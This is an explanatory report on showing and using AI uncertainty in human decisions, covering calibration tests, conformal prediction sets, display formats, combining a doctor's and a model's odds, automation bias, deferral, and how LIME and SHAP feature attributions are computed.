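Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at 50%. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020) set out the calculation for a committee of models in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*. The entropy of the members' average probability gives the total uncertainty. The average of the members' separate entropies estimates the aleatoric part, because looking at one model at a time leaves out any doubt about which model is right. Subtracting the aleatoric part from the total leaves an estimate of the epistemic part, which reflects disagreement between the members.

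| | Every member gives 50% | Half give 10%, half give 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 50% | 50% |
| Total uncertainty | H(0.5) = 1 bit | H(0.5) = 1 bit |
| Average member entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | H(0.1) = H(0.9) = 0.47 bits |
| Disagreement (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

When every member of the committee gives 50%, the operator should treat both outcomes as equally likely. They can weigh how bad each possible mistake would be, prepare for both outcomes, or order a different kind of test. When the committee splits, the 50% is only the midpoint between two incompatible forecasts, so nobody should base a plan on it. The operator should then look for what is unusual about the case, ask someone who knows such cases, or wait if waiting is safe. The developer should collect more cases like it.

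Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the model gets the same kinds of input. If a patient has a cough and a fever, the probability of pneumonia may stay at 50% however many such patients the hospital records, but an X-ray might show whether the patient has it. Acquiring other kinds of data can reduce both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which is the idea behind *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025).

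The members of a committee can agree and still be wrong. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows that a bias the method doesn't account for makes aleatoric uncertainty look too large and epistemic uncertainty too small. A committee trained on the pneumonia records from the start of this report would probably have agreed that asthma patients were at low risk. That agreement would have given no information about the danger of moving them to the ward, because the effect of an intervention has its own uncertainty.

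There is also reason to doubt that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty works as intended. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reviews evidence that the two estimates are often almost perfectly correlated. They were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which epistemic estimates should do better, and at predicting where human labellers would disagree, which aleatoric estimates should do better. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes similar coupling in models that mark out regions of an image. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that researchers don't even share a definition of the two kinds of uncertainty.

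Better model designs may help. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains a separate part of the model for each kind of uncertainty, which substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks. But the aleatoric part learns from data that record how ambiguous each case is, which many organisations probably don't have.

A designer can check whether an uncertainty score is useful without settling this dispute. Shaker and Hüllermeier rank test cases by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain 10%, 20% and so on, and plot the model's accuracy on the rest. If the score is good, accuracy rises as more cases are removed, whereas it stays flat if cases are removed at random. To justify a separate "unfamiliar case" warning, the designer should also test the model on cases from a clinic or machine missing from the training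 data, and check whether that specific warning appears.

### Testing calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its predictions come true as often as its stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% come true. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network's scores need not be calibrated, even though they often look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

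The test needs cases that have known outcomes and were not used in training. The assessor groups them by stated probability and counts how many came true in each group. In small groups, the share that comes true can vary a lot by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 cases an 80% probability, usually between 72 and 88 of them will come true, so a count of 60 is cause for alarm but 75 is not. Developers can often correct a miscalibrated model by adjusting its scores on held-out cases like these, and should then test it again on fresh cases.

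Calibrated probabilities let operators make decisions based on how bad they consider each kind of error. Suppose a doctor considers missing a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, 49 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Referring a patient is then worthwhile whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 2%, even if a harmless rash is far more likely.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, however. In the pneumonia data, 10.86% of patients died, so a model that gave every patient a 10.86% risk would have been perfectly calibrated on that data but useless for choosing whom to admit.

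A model can also be calibrated on average but inaccurate for a particular group. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of a complication for each of 1,000 patients. The complication occurs in 162 of the 900 younger patients (18%) and 38 of the 100 oldest (38%). The total is 200, or 20%, so the model passes the test even though it understates the risk to the oldest patients by almost half. The obvious remedy is to repeat the test for each group that matters. A stronger standard, *multicalibration*, requires calibration in many overlapping groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues note that it often needs too much data to be practical when there are many possible answers.

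### Building a prediction set

An interface can show a *prediction set* instead of a single answer with a percentage. This is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. *Conformal prediction* builds such lists from any model's scores. For a skin-disease model with a target of 90%, the common "split" version works as follows.

1. Set aside 99 past cases that the model did not train on and whose true diagnosis is known.
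2. Give each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A case where the model gave the truth 70% scores 0.30.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90 as the threshold. Say the 90th smallest score is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose error score would be 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

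If the model gives the new patient eczema 60%, psoriasis 25%, ringworm 10% and melanoma 5%, the list is "eczema or psoriasis".

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. The model doesn't have to be calibrated or even good, but a poor model will produce long lists.

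The guarantee holds on average over similar cases, not for each patient. Lists might contain the correct answer 97% of the time for common conditions but only 70% of the time for an unusual group. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that still describe such lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

The average also covers all the sets of 99 cases that the clinic might have collected. For one particular set, the long-run rate will usually fall between 83% and 95%; with 999 cases, it would usually fall between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee, which holds for a calibration set of any size, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on sets that are too small.

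The guarantee fails when the population shifts. If the clinic buys a different camera or starts seeing children, the old threshold may exclude the true answer far more than 10% of the time, while the screen looks the same. Some methods reweight the old cases, which requires knowing how the population has changed, or move the threshold as errors come to light, which requires learning the true answers soon enough.

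Finally, the list treats all mistakes alike. It left out melanoma, which had a 5% probability, although the doctor in the earlier example would refer a patient at anything above 2%. It also doesn't show which listed diagnosis is more likely. For a rare and deadly condition, the designer should show the calibrated probability separately.

### Whether prediction sets help people decide

Prediction sets can improve people's decisions, at least in tasks that need no expertise. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. The tasks were to name objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identify emotions in online comments, and classify names in sentences. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets, which varied in length but included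 the correct answer about as often as the lists of three.

Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than the fixed lists in every task. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with lists of three. People did best when the set contained a single answer. A new group given slightly longer sets, with an average of 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, had a lower accuracy of 56.9%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

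In two of the three tasks, the model alone did better than the people it was helping. Its top answer on the emotion task was right 67.2% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence for using conformal sets rather than fixed lists, but weaker evidence for having a person choose from the set.

A stricter design makes people choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared it with a lenient design that let people give another answer. The 2,751 participants classified images of animals, vehicles and everyday objects. Without help they were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the model. The strict design beat the lenient one across the range of settings that performed well, so going outside the set must have hurt accuracy more often than it helped.

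This result counts against giving the operator the last word. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their design to flight systems that block certain actions by a pilot. But their participants were not experts, and the images came from the same collection as the calibration cases, which favoured the guarantee. In a clinic whose patients differ from those cases, the set could omit melanoma, and the strict design would then stop a dermatologist who recognised one from entering the diagnosis. The experiment supports making people think before they choose an answer outside the set, but it does not justify removing that option in high-stakes work.

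*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, extends the idea to a series of decisions. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire. An AI agent scored each possible move, and players could choose only moves that scored close to the best. An algorithm tuned how close the scores had to be, and so how much freedom players had. Players with narrowed choices did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent alone. The narrowed lists come with no 90% guarantee, and the result may not hold in real firefighting. Still, people here improved on an AI that outperformed unaided players, which they did not manage in the emotion task.

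Prediction sets do not help all groups equally. In a follow-up with 600 people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) included a task in which participants guessed the occupation of a person in a photograph. The sets contained the correct occupation 89.7% of the time overall, but the rate differed by 11.4 percentage points between age groups. The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, so that the sets contain the correct answer about 90% of the time for every group. This made the sets longer for groups that were harder for the model to classify, and participants' gains in accuracy became more unequal across groups in all three tasks. For photographs of older people, participants did slightly worse with these sets than with no help, though that difference could be due to chance.

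The researchers recommend equalising the length of the sets instead. That may be too simple for medicine, because a short set that often omits the right diagnosis for older patients is also dangerous. For each group, an assessor should check the length of the sets, how often they include the right diagnosis, and how accurate people's decisions are.

### Choosing a display

The same skin case could appear on the screen in at least six ways.

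| Display | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "Melanoma: 5%" | The operator can weigh it against the costs | Looks exact even when the model is badly calibrated |
| Frequency | "5 in 100 patients like this had melanoma" | Recalls actual cases | "Like this" may hide a subgroup |
| Verbal label | "Melanoma unlikely" | Quick to read | People differ over what "unlikely" means |
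| Range | "Melanoma: 2% to 12%" | Shows that the estimate is itself uncertain | Operators may misread its width |
| Prediction set | "Eczema or psoriasis" | Narrows the choice at a known average error rate | Leaves out rare dangers |
| Abstention | "No diagnosis: refer to a dermatologist" | Doesn't invite reliance on a weak answer | Someone must handle the referred cases |

Evidence for particular formats is patchy. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin-cancer screening experiment in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. That makes frequencies a sensible default for single risks, but one experiment can't show that they suit every task.

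Adding a verbal confidence label to a numerical forecast changes what people do, even if the designer meant it only as decoration. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), people saw a numerical risk forecast and the forecaster's confidence in it, then decided whether to turn something off as a precaution. At a 25% risk, a "low confidence" label generally made them more likely to turn it off than a "high confidence" label did. At 50% and 75%, it made them less likely to. They apparently gave the number less weight when the label said "low confidence", which is reasonable.

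Vague hedging seems to be worse. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedged wording made people less confident and less willing to accept answers, whether good or bad, but no more accurate.

If a model is allowed to abstain, its users need to plan who will handle the cases it leaves unanswered. For example, if it abstains on the most uncertain 20% of 500 scans a day, someone has to read those 100 scans, which will often be the hard ones.

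### When showing uncertainty makes professionals less confident

Rollwagen and colleagues tested a scheduling tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers. The tool forecast patients' care needs and staff absences over the next 30 days. All the participants used it with a plain forecast line and with a shaded band around the line, showing the range expected to contain the true value 95% of the time. They then used a version that added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened.

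Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 with the plain line and 3.94 with the band. It was 4.44 when they could also see the track record, but this increase over the band alone could be due to chance, or to practice, because that version always came last.

On a score where 1 is perfect, the participants averaged at least 0.94 with every version when they used the forecast to find the days that needed action. But they scored between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked to find the days with the most or least uncertainty. They often looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, even after reading a note that explained the width. Some who understood the width still had no use for it, including one who asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?"

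A display should sometimes lower planners' confidence, because a plain line makes a 30-day forecast of sick leave look more precise than it can be. But a useful display would make them more careful only on the days when the forecast is weak. These participants mostly couldn't tell which days those were, so their loss of confidence was probably a general unease. The study also can't show how confident they should have been, because the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks.

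Raising people's confidence would be an equally poor goal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. In the nurse-scheduling study, too, confidence was not significantly related to performance.

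*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, though the difference was at most about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. An evaluation should therefore compare the operator's confidence when the model was right with their confidence when it was wrong. A display that widens this gap is working, even if average confidence falls.

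For nurse scheduling, the better design is probably a short message that links the uncertainty to an action, such as "Absences on Friday are hard to predict: consider a nurse on call". One participant said they would plan extra staff if uncertainty about absences was high. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend this kind of guidance but have not yet tested it.

### How far to use a language model's stated confidence

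A language model can add "I am 90% sure" to any answer, but this is generated text, and the figure may not match how often the model is right. It may still carry some information. A designer can check this by running the calibration test on a few hundred questions like those the operator will ask. The result will hold only for that model version, set of instructions and type of question. Without such a test, the interface should not present the figure as a probability.

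Researchers can often use a better measure of uncertainty than the stated figure. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) builds 90% prediction sets for medical multiple-choice questions from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the answer options as it generates its reply. It uses 30% of the questions to set the threshold and the rest for testing. This method requires the supplier to expose those probabilities, and it requires a fixed list of options, which a free-text treatment plan doesn't have.

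Stated confidence could also serve as the raw score in conformal prediction, which doesn't require the score to be accurate. The prediction sets will be small if the model's percentages distinguish good answers from bad ones, and will contain almost every option if the percentages are worthless. The designer can therefore use the size of the sets to judge whether the percentages are informative.

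Language models also seem to be bad at judging when they need help. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and mathematics, and let them ask a person or a tool for help. Either the language model decided when to ask, or a separate rule estimated the chance that help would improve the answer and requested it whenever that chance exceeded a threshold. The only way to find out whether help would have mattered is to ask for it, so the rule also requested help at random in a small share of the remaining cases and used the results to correct its threshold.

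When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided for itself when to ask for help, it asked far more often than under the rule in all four areas, yet it missed roughly as many or more of the cases where help would have improved the answer. Unnecessary requests produce the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Newer models may judge better, but a threshold set on real outcomes gives the designer a measured rate of missed cases, and letting the model decide does not.

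Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer has risks too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty on relations within the answer made people less likely to click on links or search the web. They seem to have treated the marks as a sign that someone had already checked the answer. An interface that flags a doubtful claim should put the source beside it so that the operator can check the claim.

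## Combine the operator's judgement with the model's

Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and a doctor who has examined the patient puts the chance at 30%. The doctor has to make one decision using both estimates. Hattab uses the term *double uncertainty* for the general problem that both the model and the person using it are uncertain. Hattab's list of the person's doubts covers what the system is doing, why, and what an intervention would achieve. The list should also include the doctor's doubt about the patient, because the examination may have turned up evidence that the model lacks.

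These doubts concern different things (the patient, the model and the treatment), so adding them up makes no sense. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the model scored someone else's scan. If it did, the score is irrelevant to this patient, whose risk is then the clinic's usual rate, say 10%. Leaving the examination aside, the doubt about the scan lowers the chance of disease from the model's estimate of 80% to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%. The doubt about treatment needs a separate estimate, as it did for the asthma patients.

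### How to combine 80% and 30%

The calculation is easiest in *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 (80 ÷ 20), and 30% is odds of 3/7. The *base rate* is the share of such patients who have the disease. Both estimates already take it into account, so multiplying them counts it twice, and the rule divides by it once:

combined odds = model's odds × doctor's odds ÷ base-rate odds

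If half of such patients are ill, the base-rate odds are 1 and the combined odds are 4 × 3/7 = 1.71, or a 63% chance of illness. If only 10% are ill, the base-rate odds are 1/9 and the combined odds are 4 × 3/7 × 9 = 15.4, or 94%.

Estimates of 80% and 30% can combine to 94% in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, because the examination raised the doctor's estimate from 10% to 30% and so is evidence for the disease. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, the same 30% means that the examination was evidence against it. Averaging the two estimates gives 55% in both clinics, which is too low in both and much too low in the first.

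The rule requires both estimates to be calibrated, to start from the same base rate and to rest on independent evidence. Independence means that, among patients who are ill and among those who are not, the doctor's estimate doesn't help to predict the model's. This is the hardest condition to meet. A doctor who sees the model's 80% first may raise their own estimate from 30% to 50%, and in the 10% clinic the rule then gives 97%. A doctor with no evidence of their own may adopt the 80%, and the rule then gives more than 99%, although the right answer is still 80% because the only evidence is the model's.

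An operator and a model can also make the same error without seeing each other's answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI system each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags always come from the same shadow on an X-ray, the second adds no information. A doctor who took the agreement as confirmation would then treat about 14 healthy patients for every ill one.

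Amin and colleagues call this mistake *correlation neglect* and work out when it makes AI advice harmful. In their model, the person and the AI each have some of the available clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If the overlap is below half, the advice helps even if the person ignores the overlap. If it is above half, advice from a weak AI makes the person's estimates worse.

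For example, suppose the overlap is two-thirds and the doctor's clues are worth as much as the general knowledge everyone starts with. By their formulas, the assisted doctor beats both the doctor alone and the AI alone only if the AI's information is worth between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the doctor's. Below that range, the doctor does better without the AI's advice, and above it, the AI does better without the doctor. With an overlap above three-quarters, the assisted doctor never beats both.

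These results assume a hypothetical person who makes exactly one kind of mistake and never learns from it. In the same model, someone who allowed for the overlap would always gain from the advice. The practical suggestion is sound either way: developers should train the AI to predict what people miss, and the interface should help operators separate new evidence from evidence they already have.

### When two judges can beat the better one

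Suppose a model diagnoses 85 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor 80. If the doctor is right only where the model is also right, choosing between their answers can give at most 85 correct diagnoses. If the doctor correctly diagnoses 10 of the 15 patients the model gets wrong, 95 is possible, but only if someone can tell who is right whenever they disagree.

A person and an AI show *complementarity* when together they make fewer errors than either would alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that the pair may also arrive at an answer neither had proposed. Complementarity is harder to achieve than an improvement on the person's own results. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can get that improvement just by always following an AI that is better than they are, in which case it is unclear why they are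 needed.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much the errors of people and machines overlap. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, then used a statistical model to combine their answers in pairs. The estimated correlation between a person's scores and a machine's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. A person paired with a machine could therefore do better than two people or two machines, even when one partner was less accurate. But if the gap in accuracy was too large, the more accurate partner did better when paired with another of the same kind, whether person or machine.

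That comparison is with other pairs, so it does not show that the mixed pair beats the better single judge. The programs also date from before 2022, and pairing a person with a machine probably helps less now in tasks where machines have since become much better than people.

The most usable finding is that asking people how confident they are can improve the pair's accuracy, and a rating takes the operator only one click. Participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On the most distorted images, adding these ratings raised the pair's accuracy from 63.6% to 68.6% when the statistical model otherwise used only the answers. When it also used the machine's confidence and corrected for each side's typical mistakes, the gain was smaller, from 73.8% to 74.8%.

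Someone also has to record both the operator's answer and the model's answer for each case. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, except under restrictive conditions, no rule for combining two calibrated forecasts is guaranteed to improve on them without data on how they vary together. A hospital that logs only the final decision can't estimate how much its doctors' errors overlap with its model's.

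### When a calibrated score misleads

A score can be perfectly calibrated and still mislead a doctor who has an opinion of their own. Consider 200 invented patients.

| | Doctor's suspicion is low | Doctor's suspicion is high | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives 40% | 60, of whom 12 are ill (20%) | 40, of whom 28 are ill (70%) | 100, of whom 40 are ill (40%) |
| Model gives 60% | 40, of whom 24 are ill (60%) | 60, of whom 36 are ill (60%) | 100, of whom 60 are ill (60%) |

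The right-hand column matches the scores exactly. The doctor's suspicions are also informative, since 64% of the patients who worry the doctor are ill, compared with 36% of the rest. But among the patients who worry the doctor, those with the *lower* score are more often ill. This could happen if, when the score is 40%, the doctor's suspicion rests on a sign missing from the model's inputs, and when the score is 60%, it rests on signs the score already reflects.

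Now suppose treatment is worthwhile only above a 65% risk. The doctor should then treat only the 40 patients in the top middle cell. No sensible doctor would arrive at that policy, because it means treating a worrying patient with a score of 40% but not an equally worrying one with a score of 60%.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that such cases exist for a broad class of decisions. Its remedy is to make the scores *human-aligned*, so that more confidence from either the person or the model never goes with a lower chance that the prediction is true. One way to do this is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the interface would ask for the doctor's suspicion first and then show 70% or 20% instead of 40%. The screen should make clear that the new figure already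 includes the doctor's opinion, or the doctor will count it again.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black, saw a calibrated AI's probability and could then change their guess. When the first guess was a poor bet, players in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best bet at least 15 percentage points more often. Recalibrating the scores in the worst-aligned group gained only about 2 points, and the evidence for that gain was strong only where the first guess was already the best bet.

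The 2 points are the better guide for a designer because an interface can change only the scores. To produce poor alignment, the researchers showed some groups unrepresentative cards, so those groups differed in the quality of their own evidence as well as in the scores.

Training may call for yet another display. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices practised with the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, but saw its probabilities displayed in one of three ways. They then made judgements without it. The display that best matched the AI's accuracy did not necessarily train them best. This is a reason to use separate displays for training and for real work, where a deliberately distorted probability could lead to a wrong treatment.

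### What people know about their own accuracy

All these methods depend on operators having some idea of when they are right. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested people on 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test. In the second study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone, and the researchers promised participants extra money for estimating their own scores accurately.

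| | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The AI raised scores by more than three points, but people overestimated their performance just as much with or without it. The headline of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore goes beyond what this comparison supports. The AI group took about 52 minutes, compared with 25 for the others, and scored slightly below ChatGPT's own average of 13.65.

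In the first study, 246 people all used ChatGPT and rated their confidence in each answer. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, so a high rating was little evidence that an answer was right. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and somewhat worse at estimating their scores, though the link was weak.

People are no better at judging the AI's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. On the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, they scored about 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the models contained useful information that their explanations left out. Longer explanations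 made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then selected the responses in which the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people were better at judging the model's answers, but their own final answers were no more accurate. Most people who knew that the model's answer was doubtful lacked the knowledge to find a better one. A warning helps an operator much more if they can act on it, for instance by ordering a test or calling a specialist.

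In *Why not both?* (2025), participants guessed whether people described in census records earned more than $100,000 a year. The abstract gives 120 participants and the methods section 112. They answered alone, saw a model's prediction and answered again. The study used equal numbers of cases chosen to produce each combination of a sure or unsure participant and a sure or unsure model. Accuracy rose mainly when the participant was unsure and the model was sure, in three of the four versions of the display. When the participant was sure and the model was unsure, almost nothing changed.

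People's own confidence affected how much they said they relied on the model more than the model's confidence did. They reported relying on it about 13% less when they were confident in themselves, and about 5% more when the model's confidence was high. Giving more weight to their own confidence makes sense if they know when they are right, but the logic-test results suggest that they often don't.

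Hattab expects double uncertainty to leave users unable to form a clear plan and act on it. The people in these experiments mostly carried on, with more confidence than their results justified. An interface therefore has to make users less confident, where that is warranted, at least as often as it has to reassure them.

### Automation bias and undue rejection

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The opposite error is to reject correct output. Reducing one can increase the other, so an assessor has to count both.

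Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 200 patients. The model is right in 120 cases and the doctor in the other 80. The doctor switches to the model's answer in 110 of the 120 cases where the model is right, but also in 60 of the 80 where it is wrong. The doctor ends up right in 130 cases, more than the model's 120 or the doctor's original 80. The hospital, alarmed by the 60 right answers the doctor abandoned, warns its staff not to trust the model. The doctor now abandons only 30 right answers but accepts only 70 of the model's 120. The warning halves automation bias but reduces the number of correct diagnoses from 130 to 120.

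A high rate of agreement does not by itself prove automation bias. In the language-model experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time, although it was right only about half the time. But when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right 39% of the time on the same questions. These participants had little reason to overrule the model more often. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's image study, people who could choose answers outside the prediction set also did worse than people who could not.

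Experts have more to lose by deferring to a model. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and others in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions poorly with what they already knew. An organisation can build the same error into its rules, as the hospital in Nevada did when its protocol required staff to treat a sepsis alert as an order.

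### When the operator should see the model's answer

The order of events decides whether an independent human judgement exists at all. Designers have four main options.

| Procedure | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the AI's answer | Keeps the operator's evidence separate and on record | Takes time in every case; people may cling to their first answer |
| See the AI's answer at once | Fast | Nobody can tell agreement from copying |
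| See it on request | Leaves easy cases to the operator | Operators must know when they need help |
| The system defers some cases to the operator | Saves attention for selected cases | The operator gets the hard cases, often without the model's view |

Judging first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, designing the task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. Another form is delaying the answer. Amin and colleagues report that explanations alone do not seem to reduce overreliance and sometimes increase it, and they cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing did reduce it. A designer needs to know more than whether overreliance fell, because the doctor in the example above also relied less after the warning.

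*Why not both?* gives some support for judging first. Participants who then saw the model's prediction with its probability did better than they had alone, and better than the model's 75%. But every participant judged first, as did every player in the card game, so neither experiment can show that judging first is better than seeing the model's answer immediately. The stronger reason for judging first is that the arithmetic for combining a doctor's 30% with the model's 80% is valid only if the doctor reached the 30% independently.

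An extra minute on each of 200 cases a day adds up to more than three hours. A hospital that can't spare the time could require a first judgement in a random tenth of cases. This would still show how often doctors and the model make the same errors, and how often doctors give up a right answer. For rare, serious and unhurried decisions, requiring a first judgement every time seems worth the extra time.

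Showing the model's answer immediately makes sense when seconds matter or the operator has little to add, but it also encourages operators to copy it. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and taking the answer.

People are poor judges of how often they will use AI help that is available on request. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people expected to use AI on 33% of simple tasks but used it on 47%. On the easy versions, they expected to use it 20% of the time and used it 38% of the time. The researchers found no evidence that using it saved time or effort. Designers who intend a "show AI opinion" button for occasional use should check the logs to see whether operators press it by habit.

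Deferral keeps the operator from copying the model's answer, because the system usually passes a case to a person without giving its own opinion. But choosing which cases to defer is hard. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated language model that is wrong 25% of the time. To get its error rate down to 5%, the model has to withhold more than half of its correct answers.

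If the 5% refers to the answers the model still gives, out of 1,000 questions it would answer fewer than 400 and pass more than 600 to operators, most of which it would have answered correctly. This is acceptable if the operators have time and are good at the task. If they are overworked, or no better than the model on those cases, deferral shifts the errors from the model to the operators. The designer should therefore measure operators' accuracy on the deferred cases, since their average over all cases will be higher.

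Whichever order a designer chooses, the doctor with a 30% estimate needs to know what evidence the model's 80% is based on. The model's estimate deserves a lot of extra weight if it comes from a blood test the doctor has not seen, but little if it comes from the same cough the doctor heard. Many interfaces try to show this with a score for each input.

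## Decide what a feature attribution can and cannot tell the operator

A *feature attribution* scores how much each input of a model contributed to one output. A screen might show "blood test +35, cough +20, age −5" beside an 80% forecast that a patient is ill. A doctor could use this to check whether the forecast depends on the cough they have already heard or on a blood test they haven't seen. People also read such lists as explanations of why the patient is ill, or as advice on what to change. How the software computes the scores determines which of these readings is justified. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

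### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a model's behaviour around one case with a simple weighted sum. It works with any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of an email or the patches of an image.
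2. Create a large number of variants, often 5,000, by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight, with more weight for variants that resemble the original case.
5. Find the weighted sum of a few parts that best reproduces the model's outputs. The weights in this sum are the scores.

For a model that predicts flu, the result might be that "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour and "no fatigue" counts against.

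Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. A model that labels sepia photographs "retro" reacts to the colour of the whole image, so no list of patches can explain the label. If the model's output is far from linear near the case, no weighted sum will fit it well. The software can measure how closely the sum reproduces the model's outputs, and an interface should show the result, because a list from a bad fit looks as convincing as one from a good fit.

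### How SHAP works

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses a rule from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. The software starts from the model's average output, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time and records how the output moves at each step. An input's score is its average step over all the possible orders:

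φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. The value v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

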